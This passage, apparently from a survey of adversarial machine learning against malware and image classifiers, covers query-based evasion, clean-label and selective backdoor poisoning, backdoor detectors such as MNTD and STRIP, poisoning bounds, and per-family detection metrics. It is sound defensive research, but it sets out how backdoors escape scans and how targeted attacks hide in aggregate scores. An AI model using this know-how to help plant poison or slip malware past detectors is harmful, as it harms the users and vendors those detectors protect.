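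They tested five attacks on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The median number of queries needed to reach a fixed distance from the original picture ranged from 328 to 9,731, depending on the attack and on how it measured distance. Pictures at the usual size for this network have about 150,000 colour values, each a feature, so all the medians are far below the minimum of one query per feature that Nelson and colleagues proved for convex classifiers. The attacks can use fewer queries because they stop once the change is small enough and don't have to show that no smaller change would work, and an attacker with a message to deliver can usually do the same.

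Evading malware detectors takes a similar number of queries. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports that its method needed up to 786 queries for the hardest files against PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDFs, and as few as 427 against another, Hidost. The method also had to check whether the altered files were still malicious, which took up to 2,073 tests for Hidost.

Copying a network exactly can take far more queries. The method in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) recovers the parameters from labels alone, but the number of queries is proportional to 2ⁿ for a network with n neurons, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Other researchers presented a polynomial-time method in 2025, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that it is always polynomial. The obstacle is neurons that are almost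 always active. To recover the parameters of one, the attacker has to find an input that switches it off, and this becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

An attacker doesn't need an exact copy, though. They can label a set of inputs with the target's answers and train a substitute on them, and inputs that fool the substitute often fool the target too. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) uses substitute models to guide a search that relies only on the target's labels. Attackers therefore seldom have to choose between copying and evading. A rough copy can save queries, and the attacker can use the remaining queries to correct the copy's mistakes near the one sample they need to get through.

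Researchers still focus on this restricted attacker. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the model's top label, not its scores, gradients or parameters.

A low query count can still be too high, because a security system reacts to some queries more strongly than to others. Debenedetti and colleagues write the cost of a search as

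cost = Q_total·c₀ + Q_flagged·c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the classifier flags, such as a suspended account. At least half the queries were flagged in every attack they tested, and up to 84% in one. The search with a median of 328 queries had a median of 244 flagged ones. If a platform closed an account after ten flagged uploads, disguising one picture would use up 25 accounts.

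The corner search shows the same weakness more clearly. To establish that a given amount of change is too small to evade detection, the attacker has to see every corner flagged. With 100 features, that means 200 flagged queries in a row. Confirming that a disguise uses nearly the smallest change that works therefore takes many of the queries that attract attention, so an attacker who can accept a larger change has good reason to stop early.

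Debenedetti and colleagues also designed attacks that draw fewer flags. One evaded a commercial detector of sexual images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the attack it was based on. For straight-line distance, the version with the fewest flags reduced them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. That trade makes sense only if a flagged query harms the attacker about a thousand times as much as an unflagged one.

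## Poisoning the training data to protect chosen samples only

Searching for a way to disguise malware takes queries, which can expose the attacker. An attacker who can add files to the training data can instead change the classifier and leave the malware mostly unchanged. As in targeted evasion, the goal is to get only chosen samples past the classifier.

Outsiders can get files into an antivirus company's training data through public scanning services, but they usually can't choose the labels. Researchers call an attack that works within this limit a clean-label attack. The attacker can submit a harmless app, which the company correctly labels benign, but can't submit ransomware and have the company label it benign.

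### One file, or any file with the trigger

In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker poisons the defender's training data to make the resulting classifier give f(x) = 0 for one chosen file x. The file doesn't change, so the attack also suits someone who can't modify it. The attack helps nobody else, except perhaps the owners of very similar files.

A backdoor attack trains the classifier to treat some pattern, the trigger, as a sign of a benign file. If A(x, m) is the file x with the trigger m added, then after a conventional backdoor attack f(A(x, m)) = 0 for nearly any malicious x, while files without the trigger get the same labels as before. The attacker doesn't need to decide in advance which files to protect, because the attacker, or anyone else who learns the trigger, can add it to malware written a year later. The trusted content in the Cylance bypass acted much like a trigger,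 although nobody had planted it.

A selective backdoor is narrower. Its trigger works in the attacker's own malware but, ideally, not in anyone else's.

### What the attacker has to know

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tested instance-targeted poisoning by attackers with realistic limits. FAIL stands for the four things they limited: the features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm, the training instances the attacker has, and leverage (the features the attacker can change).

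The StingRay attack starts with benign samples that already resemble the target, makes them resemble it a little more, and drops any that would noticeably lower the classifier's accuracy. Each poison sample still looks benign, but together they can move the decision boundary past the target.

An attacker with full knowledge succeeded in half of 1,717 attempts against the Android detector Drebin. The successful attacks needed an average of 77 poison samples, or 0.09% of a training set of about 85,000. The detector kept 99% of its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged files that are malicious. Most failed attempts reached the limit of 425 poison samples, so some targets were probably too far from the decision boundary.

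Weaker attackers did worse. Each first tried the attack on their own classifier, and the table compares those results with the results on the target classifier.

| Attacker's limits | Success in rehearsal | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Trains with a different algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Has 10% of the training samples | 69% | 27% |
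| Has other samples from the same source, about half as many | 36% | 29% |
| Can change only the features in an app's manifest file | 32% | 32% |

Features hidden from the attacker reduced the attack's success the most, and the attacker could not see this in rehearsal. To find out whether the poison had worked, the attacker would have to submit the real malware to the retrained detector, the kind of query that poisoning was meant to avoid.

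The researchers also checked whether poison samples would get the benign label the attack requires. They altered thousands of apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals still counted as benign, 89% also counted as benign.

StingRay was less precise against an image classifier. It succeeded 70% of the time, but accuracy fell by about 3% because the labels of pictures similar to the target changed too. Only 6% of attempts worked against a system that predicts which software flaws will be exploited. Many of that system's features come from public vulnerability databases, and the attacker could influence only those from Twitter.

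### A backdoor for one malware family

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang and colleagues turned malware authors' indifference to their rivals' malware into a design goal. Their attacker wants three things from files that carry the trigger:

- the attacker's own malware passes as benign,
- other malware is still flagged,
- benign files still pass.

Files without the trigger should get the same labels as before. The attacker looks for a trigger m that minimises

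λ₁·L(own malware, benign) + λ₂·L(other malware, malicious) + λ₃·L(benign files, benign) + λ₄·|m|.

Each L is the classifier's average loss on files of that kind with the trigger added, measured against the label the attacker wants, and |m| is the number of features in the trigger. The researchers set λ₁ to 5 and both λ₂ and λ₃ to 1, so the attacker prioritizes protecting their own malware and tolerates some accidental protection of other malware.

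Selective protection is possible because programs by the same author tend to resemble each other. The trigger is meant to complete a pattern that these programs already share, and to have little effect in a program that lacks the rest of the pattern. The best trigger depends on the poisoned classifier, and the poisoned classifier depends on the trigger, so the method alternates between improving the trigger and updating a local copy of the classifier.

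The dataset contained 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. The researchers counted an app as benign if no VirusTotal engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and discarded the rest. Two thirds of the apps went into training. The target classifier was a small neural network that took 10,000 features as input. The poison made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. Each was a benign app with the trigger added and its label unchanged.

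They ran the attack to protect each of ten malware families in turn. The table shows how much malware evaded detection once it carried the trigger, excluding samples that the clean classifier already missed.

| Family to protect | Samples | Own malware that passed | Other malware that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 98% | 18% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 98% | 23% |
| Adwo | 60 | 81% | 28% |
| Youmi | 65 | 80% | 48% |
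| Cussul | 117 | 92% | 66% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95% | 50% |
| Anydown | 188 | 96% | 14% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 93% | 9% |
| Revmob | 631 | 86% | 62% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74% | 12% |

The 66% for Cussul is the share of other malware that could use the backdoor if its authors found out about the trigger. Other authors' programs don't normally carry the trigger, and without it the detector treats them as before. The backdoored detector's F1 score on ordinary files was between 0.923 and 0.928 across all ten families, against 0.926 for the clean classifier. The backdoored detector flagged at most 0.09% of benign files with the trigger.

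The protection for Cussul and Tencentprotect also lets other malware through because these two families look like ordinary malware. A simple statistical model fitted to tell each family from the rest had an error of 0.0313 for Cussul and 0.0088 for Tencentprotect, but only 0.0006 for Mobisec. With Airpush, the problem was instead that some of its own samples failed to pass, and these usually had many suspicious features for the trigger to outweigh. Doubling λ₁ and λ₂ raised Airpush's success rate from 74% to 91%, but it also raised the share of other malware that passed from 12% to 42%.

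The attack also worked with less information, at least for some families. When the attacker planned with only 10% of the training data, 95% of Mobisec samples got through, along with 75% of Leadbolt and 49% of Tencentprotect. When the attacker planned on a network of the wrong size, at least 90% of each family still got through. With a smaller network, though, the Leadbolt backdoor was no longer selective, letting through 66% of other malware, up from 9%. None of these tests hid features from the attacker, the restriction that weakened StingRay most.

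All these results come from changing feature vectors. When the researchers put triggers into actual apps for three families, between 79% and 93% of the attacker's own malware got past the detector, as did between 4% and 42% of the other malware. Their tool extends code by Pierazzi and colleagues. The published version of that code later needed two repairs before the apps it produced would run, so it's less certain how many of the protected programs would still work. This matters less for the poison files, because a broken benign app can still end up in a training set.

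### Whether a scan can find the backdoor

Yang and colleagues expected a selective backdoor to leave a smaller trace in the classifier. They tested this mainly with MNTD, a method that trains thousands of small clean and backdoored models and learns to tell them apart. They report its AUC, which is the probability that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, and would be 0.5 for guessing.

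MNTD did hardly better than guessing against the selective backdoors, with AUCs of 0.518 (Mobisec), 0.533 (Tencentprotect) and 0.545 (Leadbolt). It scored 0.960 against a universal backdoor that the team planted in the Android classifier. It also reached 0.919 against an earlier backdoor by Severi and colleagues that protects any malware with the trigger, but that experiment isn't directly comparable because it used Windows files, a different type of classifier and 4% poison.

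Even this comparison somewhat favours the selective attack. For the universal backdoor, the researchers trained MNTD on triggers made from the features most typical of benign apps, which is where the real trigger came from, but for the selective backdoors they trained it on random features. In the tests with actual apps, they gave MNTD the exact list of 2,171 features that the attacker could use. It still did no better than chance, but that list is much longer than the one for the universal backdoor.

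It is also unclear how much of the stealth comes from selectivity. Leadbolt, which leaks least, had the highest of the three scores, and the researchers report that even the Cussul backdoor, which also works for two thirds of other malware, escaped MNTD. A smaller footprint is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The clean labels, the small amount of poison or the choice of features may explain much of the stealth. A test that kept these fixed and varied only the leak would show how much selectivity contributes.

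STRIP, another detection method, examines one file at a time. It mixes a suspect file with many clean ones and flags it if the classifier's answer hardly changes, since a strong trigger dominates any mixture. When set to wrongly flag 15% of clean files, STRIP missed a third of the files with the universal trigger and 88% to 90% of those with a selective one. A method that looks for odd clusters in the training data and one that reconstructs possible triggers also failed to distinguish poisoned classifiers from clean ones.

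### Protecting a single malicious file

A malware family is still a fairly large set of targets. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) aimed to make a classifier miss one malicious program while still catching others in its family. They call this instance poisoning, but it is a backdoor used by a single file, because the attacker adds a trigger to the program.

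They chose a target narrower than a whole family because a vendor can keep a few samples of each malware family and test every new classifier on them. That test would catch a backdoor that hides an entire family without any trigger, but not one that hides a single member.

On EMBER, a standard collection of data on Windows files, the attack reduced detection of the protected malware from 99.23% to zero. The poison made up just under 4% of the training set in the best case and 7.5% on average, compared with 0.1% in *Jigsaw Puzzle*. The data and the classifiers differ, so this doesn't prove that protecting one file takes more poison than protecting a family, but it does show that a smaller target set doesn't guarantee that an attack will need less poison. Shapira and colleagues estimate that complete success against a real vendor would take a few million uploaded files, and they suggest large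 companies or states as the likely attackers. In the payoff formula, the cost of the attack would far exceed the value of almost any single piece of malware.

### When the "integrity" victim is a benign file

The attack that used the least poison in these experiments had the opposite aim, which was to make an Android malware detector flag one particular harmless app, such as a competitor's (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025, *Trust Under Siege*). The researchers altered copies of benign apps so that antivirus engines labeled them malicious. Detectors that take their training labels from those engines then learned from the copies.

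Changing 0.015% of the training data was enough to get a chosen app flagged without much loss in the detector's overall performance. That is six files in a data set of 40,000 apps, and in some set-ups five were enough. To damage the detector broadly, the attacker had to poison 1% of the data, which lowered its performance by 15% when the researchers set it to raise few false alarms. The narrow attack needed about one sixty-seventh as much poisoned data as the broad one in the same study.

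Lan and colleagues count this as an integrity attack, but in the Berkeley scheme it is a targeted availability attack, like the focused attack on SpamBayes. The difference matters when applying the 0.015% figure to hidden malware. Getting an antivirus engine to flag a harmless file is apparently easy. To hide malware in the same way, the attacker would need the engines to label close copies of it benign, which would already mean evading them. StingRay avoids this problem by using benign apps that share only a few features with the target, but it needed about six times as large a share of the training data for a 50% success rate.

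### Poisoning without access to the training set

Some classifiers keep learning after deployment by adapting to each batch of unlabelled inputs. This helps when, for example, the camera or the weather changes. It also lets an attacker influence the classifier through ordinary test inputs, which makes evasion and poisoning harder to distinguish.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes planting a temporary backdoor in image classifiers this way. The attacker's pictures have to be in the same batch as the victim's. About 90% of pictures with the trigger then got the attacker's chosen label, while the mix of labels on the other pictures stayed close to normal. Earlier attacks pushed entire classes of pictures towards one label, and a monitor could detect the sudden rise in that label.

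The two goals conflicted in 99.9% of the experiment's optimisation steps, because the change that would most help the attack also made the other predictions at least slightly less normal. Nguyen and Nguyen prioritised the attack, since a well-hidden attack is useless if it fails. Yang's team made a similar choice when it set λ₁ to five times λ₂.

The attack is sample-wise in the sense that a picture gets the chosen label because it has the trigger, not because of its type. This works for anyone's picture, so the backdoor is universal. Nobody seems to have tried it on a malware detector, where an attacker would also have only two labels to work with.

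### How much a small share of poison can achieve

The amounts of poison in these experiments range from 0.015% to 7.5%, and each figure applies to one method and one data set. Learning theorists study what an attacker who controls a given share of the training data could do, in the worst case, to the best possible learning algorithm.

The answer depends on how flexible the classifier is. Its VC dimension, d, is the largest number of points that classifiers of its type can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points aren't in a row, but they can't split any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so d is 3. For linear classifiers with D features, d is D + 1.

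Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who sees the training set of n examples and one test input x. The attacker may then replace a share η of the examples with anything, including wrongly labelled ones, which makes this attacker stronger than a clean-label one. The targeted error is

P(some permitted replacement makes the classifier wrong about x),

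where chance decides the training set and x. If some classifier of the given type would make no mistakes on clean data, the best achievable targeted error is of order d·η.

To see where the d comes from, suppose 90% of files are of one common, harmless kind, and the other 10% are split evenly among 50 rare kinds. Each rare kind is either entirely malicious or entirely benign, and the classifier can learn any combination, so d is 50. A training set of 100,000 files has about 200 of each rare kind, and an attacker with η = 0.1% can replace 100 files.

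If the attacker's own file belongs to a rare kind, the attacker flips the labels on 100 of its 200 examples. Half the examples now say malicious and half say benign, and no algorithm can do better than guess. The same plan works for whichever rare kind the file belongs to. A random file is of a rare kind 10% of the time and the guess is wrong half the time, so the targeted error is 5%, which is exactly d·η. (This ignores chance variation in the counts.)

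An attacker who doesn't know which file will come next has to make the 100 replacements in advance. They are enough to make the classifier get one rare kind of file wrong, which adds only 0.1% to its error.

The proof that a learner can keep the targeted error down to this order uses voting. The learner splits the training data into about 7ηn parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. In the example, this gives 700 classifiers, and 100 replacements can corrupt at most 100 of them. The attack succeeds only if at least 250 of the others would misclassify x even without the attack. Each classifier trains on about 1/(7η) examples and so has an error of order d·η, which makes inputs that so many of them misclassify rare.

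### Comparing the bound with untargeted poisoning

The classic result on untargeted poisoning is by Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, each training example has a probability η of being one that an adversary supplies. No algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), and *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* stresses that this holds however much data there is. Solving for the error gives

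ε = η/(1 − η),

which for η = 0.1% is 0.1001%. The VC dimension doesn't appear in it.

This isn't directly comparable to the 5%, because Hanneke's attacker can choose which examples to corrupt and Kearns and Li's can't. A fairer comparison is with "nasty noise", in which an untargeted attacker also chooses which examples to corrupt after seeing them all. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), the best achievable error under nasty noise is 2η for ordinary classifiers and 1.5η for ones that can randomize their answers, falling to η if the learner also knows how the inputs are distributed. The attacker's ability to choose the examples therefore accounts for a factor of about two.

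The errors also measure different things. An untargeted error of 0.2% means that one poisoned classifier gets 0.2% of all inputs wrong. The targeted error assumes the attacker prepares new poison for each test input, so 5% is the chance that an attacker with one random file can get it misclassified. No single classifier in the example gets 5% of files wrong, and 50 attackers with files of 50 different kinds couldn't all succeed with 100 replacements between them. The 5% is still the relevant figure for one attacker with one file.

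To cause a 5% error across all inputs, an untargeted attacker would have to corrupt at least 2.5% of the data, or 2,500 files, while the targeted attacker needs only 100. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially a floor on the error in several such models. This floor is low when little of the data is poisoned, but it is up to d times higher under targeted poisoning.

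In real training data, unlike in the example, a malicious and a benign program can have identical features, so no classifier gets both right. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) studied this "agnostic" case in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. They measured excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best classifier of the given type on clean data, and found that the lowest achievable excess is of order √(d·η), up to logarithmic factors.

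The square root appears because a small change in the data can have a much larger effect on the learner's answer in close cases. For a single feature vector, let p be the share of programs with that vector that are malicious. A good learner should mostly answer "benign" when p is 40% and "malicious" when it is 60%. That range contains ten intervals of two percentage points, so the learner's chance of answering "malicious" must rise by roughly a tenth in at least one of them. An attacker with η = 1% picks a p in the middle of that interval and shifts the data one point up or down, away from the true label of the test file. The learner's loss is of order 0.1, which is √η. With d such vectors, the attacker can concentrate all the poisoning on the test file's vector, which multiplies the effective η by d.

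A learner that always gives the same answer to the same data does far worse in this setting, because a tiny amount of poison can push its error close to 1. The learner therefore has to randomise, but the guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the random numbers before choosing the poison.

The table compares the results for η = 0.1% and d = 50. The first two rows are for classifiers that don't answer at random, and the last two use 1 for the unknown constants.

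| Attacker | Best achievable error in the worst case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, chance decides which examples | η/(1 − η) | 0.1% |
| Untargeted, picks the examples | 2η | 0.2% |
| Targeted, a perfect classifier exists | order d·η | 5% |
| Targeted, no perfect classifier exists | excess of order √(d·η) | 22% |

The 22% is very rough. With the explicit constants that Chornomaz and colleagues give, the proven lower limit is only √(d·η)/36, or 0.6%, and the upper limit is above 100%, so it is uninformative.

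The theorem guarantees no protection for a realistic detector, such as a linear classifier with the 10,000 features in *Jigsaw Puzzle*. Its VC dimension d is 10,001, so with 0.1% poison d·η is about 10, which doesn't limit an error that can't exceed 1. Yet StingRay failed half the time against Drebin, which has more than 500,000 features. This suggests that poisoning is much harder on real data than in the worst case.

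The example with the rare kinds suggests that malware resembling little in the training set is the easiest to protect, since the attacker could outvote 200 honest examples but not the 90,000 of the common kind. *Jigsaw Puzzle* includes a small test of this. When the defender had already trained on two thirds of the target family with the correct label, the share of the family's malware that passed fell from 93% to 88% for Leadbolt and from 95% to 89% for Tencentprotect. For Mobisec it rose slightly, from 98% to nearly 100%. Knowing the family helped the defender a little at best, perhaps because those honest examples didn't carry the trigger.

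## What the overall detection rate hides

An attack on one malware family can leave a detector's overall scores almost unchanged, because the overall detection rate is an average over all malicious samples and most attackers own very few of them. Let w_g be the share of the malware in a test set that belongs to family g, and D_g the detection rate on that family. The overall detection rate is

D = Σ w_g·D_g, summed over all families.

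If the detector starts missing every sample in family g, the overall detection rate D falls by at most w_g, the family's share of malicious samples. The attacker's success rate for that family is then 100%, but if the family is small, D barely changes.

### A family too small to notice

The smallest malware family that Yang and colleagues tried to protect with a selective backdoor made up 34 of 14,775 malware samples, or 0.23%. Missing all 34 would lower the overall detection rate by at most 0.23 percentage points.

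Suppose the defender tests on a third of the malware, about 4,900 files, and the detector flags 92% of them. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 4,900) = 0.0039, or 0.39 points.

A second random test set of the same size would often give a result that differed by more than 0.23 points, so the drop from missing the whole family can't be distinguished from sampling noise. A broad fall of 10 points would be about 26 standard errors, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

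Larger test sets reduce the noise in the detection rate, but they also make a family of fixed size a smaller share of the total. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3.2 million files, with 303,000 malicious ones in the test set. Its standard classifier flagged 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The standard error is only about 0.04 points, but missing a whole family of 34 files would lower the rate by at most about 0.01 points.

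Malware families vary widely in size. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 families in the training and test sets together. The 12 largest account for 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer. Even if each of those small families had five files, a detector could miss all of them, nearly half the known families, and its overall detection rate would drop by less than one percentage point.

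Researchers in medical imaging use the term hidden stratification for poor performance on a subset of cases that a model's overall score hides. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) reported performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Unlike a patient, a malware author can choose the subset, by rewriting a file until it falls into one where the detector performs poorly.

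The overall rate also depends heavily on whose malware is in the test set. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran two classifiers on the same 44,607 malicious Windows files from 17 families. The one trained on the 2018 version of EMBER flagged 42.1% of them, but it flagged 73.4% of a second collection at the same threshold. The one from EMBER2024 flagged 97.6% of the first collection. The gap between the two classifiers is only a rough guide, because they may have had different false positive rates.

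### Comparing the same files before and after an update

A defender can test for changes more sensitively by running the old and new versions of a detector on the same files. About 11 of the 34 family members would be in the test set. If the new version missed those 11 and otherwise gave the same answers as before, the change would be easy to see. If each changed answer were equally likely to be better or worse, the chance that all 11 would be worse would be 1 in 2,048.

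Real updates change many more answers than that. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured this with the negative flip rate. For malware it is

NFR = (malicious files that the old version flagged and the new one misses) / (all malicious files).

One of the data sets had 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, and the detectors were updated with three months of new apps at a time. The negative flip rate reached about 3.5% per update with methods that adjust an existing neural network to new data, and 6.4% with a linear classifier.

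The overall detection rate can rise during such an update, because it depends on the difference between new catches and new misses. An update that newly misses 150 of the 4,900 files and newly catches 170 raises the rate by 0.4 points. If the attacker's 11 files are among the 150, the defender can't spot them from the overall rate or the total number of flips, and has to sort the new misses by family.

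Updates can be made to cause fewer accidental flips, which would make deliberate ones easier to find. When Ghiani and colleagues kept training the neural network on all the old data as well as the new, the rate was 1.2%. They got about the same result without the old data by penalising the network for changing answers that had been right, although the detection rate fell from 83.9% to 83.1%.

### One success in many attempts

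An attacker who can use any sample that passes needs only one success. If the filter in the earlier example detects 99% of malicious messages, and each message passes or fails independently, the chance that at least one of n messages passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The outcomes for messages from one sender are rarely independent, though. The table keeps the average chance of passing at 1% per message and varies how strongly the outcomes are correlated.

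| How the messages behave | At least one of 100 passes | At least one of 300 passes | Average number that pass out of 100, if any do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 95% | 1.6 |
| In batches of ten that pass or fail together | 10% | 26% | 10 |
| All pass or fail together | 1% | 1% | 100 |

Correlated errors make success rarer, but a spammer who does succeed gets more messages through. The detector is expected to miss one message in a hundred in every row, so the defender can't tell from the detection rate which row applies. A spammer who needs one success will try to make the messages as different from one another as possible, while one who needs many messages to get through may prefer to find a single weakness and reuse it.

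An attacker may also be able to tell which attempts are most likely to succeed. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) simulates burglars who must fool a bank's face recognition system into seeing several different members of staff. The burglars can choose who impersonates whom, but too many failures might set off an alarm. They therefore use the classifier's scores to estimate which pairings of burglar and staff member are most likely to work, rather than trying them at random.

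On photographs of faces, the best strategy needed between 12% and 49% as many attempts as random choice. On ImageNet, where classes of objects stood in for people, it needed between 1% and 9%. These attackers had full access to the classifier, which real ones would probably lack. But whenever an attacker can rank the options at all, a calculation that assumes every attempt has the same average chance of success will underestimate the risk.

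### Robustness against a particular goal

Lin and colleagues built their measure around what the attacker needs. The usual robustness measures consider one input at a time and ask whether an attacker can get any wrong label, or one specific wrong label. For group-based robustness, the tester instead lists every combination of errors that would count as a win. The robustness is

1 − P(the attacker achieves at least one combination on the list),

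where the attacker may change each input only within a set limit.

In the traffic sign example, the attacker wants cars to brake suddenly. The attacker can start with any speed limit sign, and succeeds if the classifier reads it as a sign to stop at once or as a limit no more than half the real one. Reading a 60 sign as a 70 sign is an error, but it doesn't achieve the attacker's goal. In the bank example, the attacker must succeed several times because three different staff members must approve before the vault opens.

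Suppose an attacker has three malicious files, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing a detector that labels files as malicious or benign. The detection rate is 80%, but the attacker succeeds 0.8% of the time if all three files must pass and about 49% of the time if any one is enough.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the older measures could substitute for group-based robustness by training 100 copies of each of several traffic sign classifiers, varying only the random starting weights. Among copies of the same classifier, the correlations of group-based robustness with accuracy and with each of the two usual robustness measures stayed between −0.4 and 0.4. The older measures were therefore a poor guide to which copy would best resist this attack. They might do better at separating very different classifiers, because copies of one classifier tend to have similar accuracy, which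 can itself keep correlations low.

The face recognition results show the gap more directly. One classifier, already hardened against attacks in general, had an accuracy of 98%, but its robustness against five burglars who needed to impersonate three of five staff members was only 25%. Further training against this threat raised the robustness to 89% and left the overall accuracy at 98%. Accuracy on the staff members' own photographs fell from 95% to 92%, a difference of about one picture. The rise in robustness was the largest among four random choices of burglars and staff, and the smallest was from 73% to 84%. Lin and colleagues worked with images and short texts, so we can't infer from these numbers how much the measure would reveal about a malware detector.

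### Detection rates for single families

The simplest improvement is to report D_g for every malware family or spam campaign, along with the lowest value. The tester should use the same threshold for all families and set it on benign files to fix the false positive rate. Otherwise a detector can raise its lowest D_g just by flagging more files, including benign ones.

The detection rate depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Košťál and Jureček quote two results for the original EMBER classifier, which caught over 92.99% of malware with a false positive rate below 0.1%, and over 98.2% with a rate below 1%. The stricter limit on false alarms roughly quadrupled the misses. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors that admitted only entries that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of benign apps. The competition tested them on both ordinary and disguised malware.

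*The Role of Domain-Specific Features in Malware Detection* (2026) gives detection rates for eight families of Mac malware, at a false positive rate of 1%. The average is 99.53%, and the lowest is 98.50%, for the "stealer" family. A defender needs to know how often one detector misses each family, but the researchers trained a separate classifier to recognise each one. They also chose the eight most common families in their data, and an attacker with rare malware has more to gain from a weakness that the average hides.

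Rates for rare families need more data than most testers have. Suppose a detector catches all 34 samples of a family. The highest true miss rate m that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − m)³⁴ = 0.05,

so m is 8.4%. An attacker with a new sample from that family could have a one in twelve chance without disguising anything.

| Samples tested, with no misses | Miss rate that is still possible |
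|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 34 | 8.4% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

In EMBER2024, only 2,538 of the 6,787 families have at least ten samples. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. Thirty-four near-copies of one program give little more information than a single sample, so Joyce and colleagues left out files that closely resembled another from the same week.

Reporting the worst family creates a further problem, because the detector will always do badly on some family by chance. If a detector had the same 8% miss rate for each of 400 families and was tested on ten samples from each, about 16 families would still have three or more misses. The defender might then spend weeks on weaknesses that don't exist. Testing new samples from those 16 families would show which results were real.

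All of this requires someone to have sorted the malware into families. According to *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022), identifying the subsets at risk is a major challenge that takes extensive knowledge of the application. Algorithms can search unlabelled data for weak groups, but the groups they find may vary with random choices in the search, so *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) averages the results over several runs. Neither approach can find a weakness if the test set contains nothing like the attacker's malware.

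### Malware that every scanner missed at first

Test sets usually contain malware that antivirus products already recognise, because the labels come from those products' verdicts. Joyce and colleagues tried to correct for this with a "challenge" set. Between September 2023 and December 2024, they looked up files within a day of their first submission to VirusTotal and again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it in the later scan. Of these files, 6,315 had initially passed all of the roughly 70 products.

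They then tested a classifier trained on the first 52 weeks of ordinary files. The table compares three groups of malware, each mixed with the same 303,000 benign files. ROC AUC is the probability that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one. PR AUC summarises the trade-off between the detection rate and the share of flagged files that are malicious.

| Malware | Malicious files | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
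|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 75 families absent from the training data | 2,709 | not given | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.954 | 0.572 |

Joyce and colleagues use the PR AUC because they consider the ROC AUC misleading when the classes are so unequal in size. But the PR AUC scores in these rows aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would score 0.5 on the ordinary test set and 0.02 on the challenge set. Part of the drop to 0.572 therefore comes from the challenge set's smaller share of malicious files.

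Two other comparisons suggest that the challenge files really are harder. The new families make up an even smaller share of their test, yet the classifier did much better on them. Going by the ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on class sizes, the chance of a malicious file scoring below a benign one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. A detection rate at a fixed false positive rate would have been more useful to a defender, but Joyce and colleagues don't give one for this set.

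The challenge set contains more than 6,000 files that had got past every scanner. If someone added them to the ordinary test set and the classifier missed all of them, the overall detection rate would fall from 94.5% to 92.6%, a visible but modest drop.

Even this set leaves out the most successful evasions. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file benign if no product flagged it on a second check at least a month after its first submission. A malicious file that was still undetected by then is therefore labelled benign, and a classifier that passes it appears to be correct. The data also don't show how many of the 6,315 files attackers deliberately disguised, since some may have passed only because they were new.

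### How much a sample has to change

All the rates so far apply to malware as the tester found it. An attacker can change a sample first, so a better test measures the detection rate as a function of the allowed change b:

D(b) = the share of malicious samples that the detector flags in every version within distance b of the original.

D(0) is the ordinary detection rate, measured before an attacker modifies any samples. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measures how many of 1,000 malicious Android apps evade a detector with a fixed false positive rate of 0.5% as an attacker adds from 0 to 30 features to each app.

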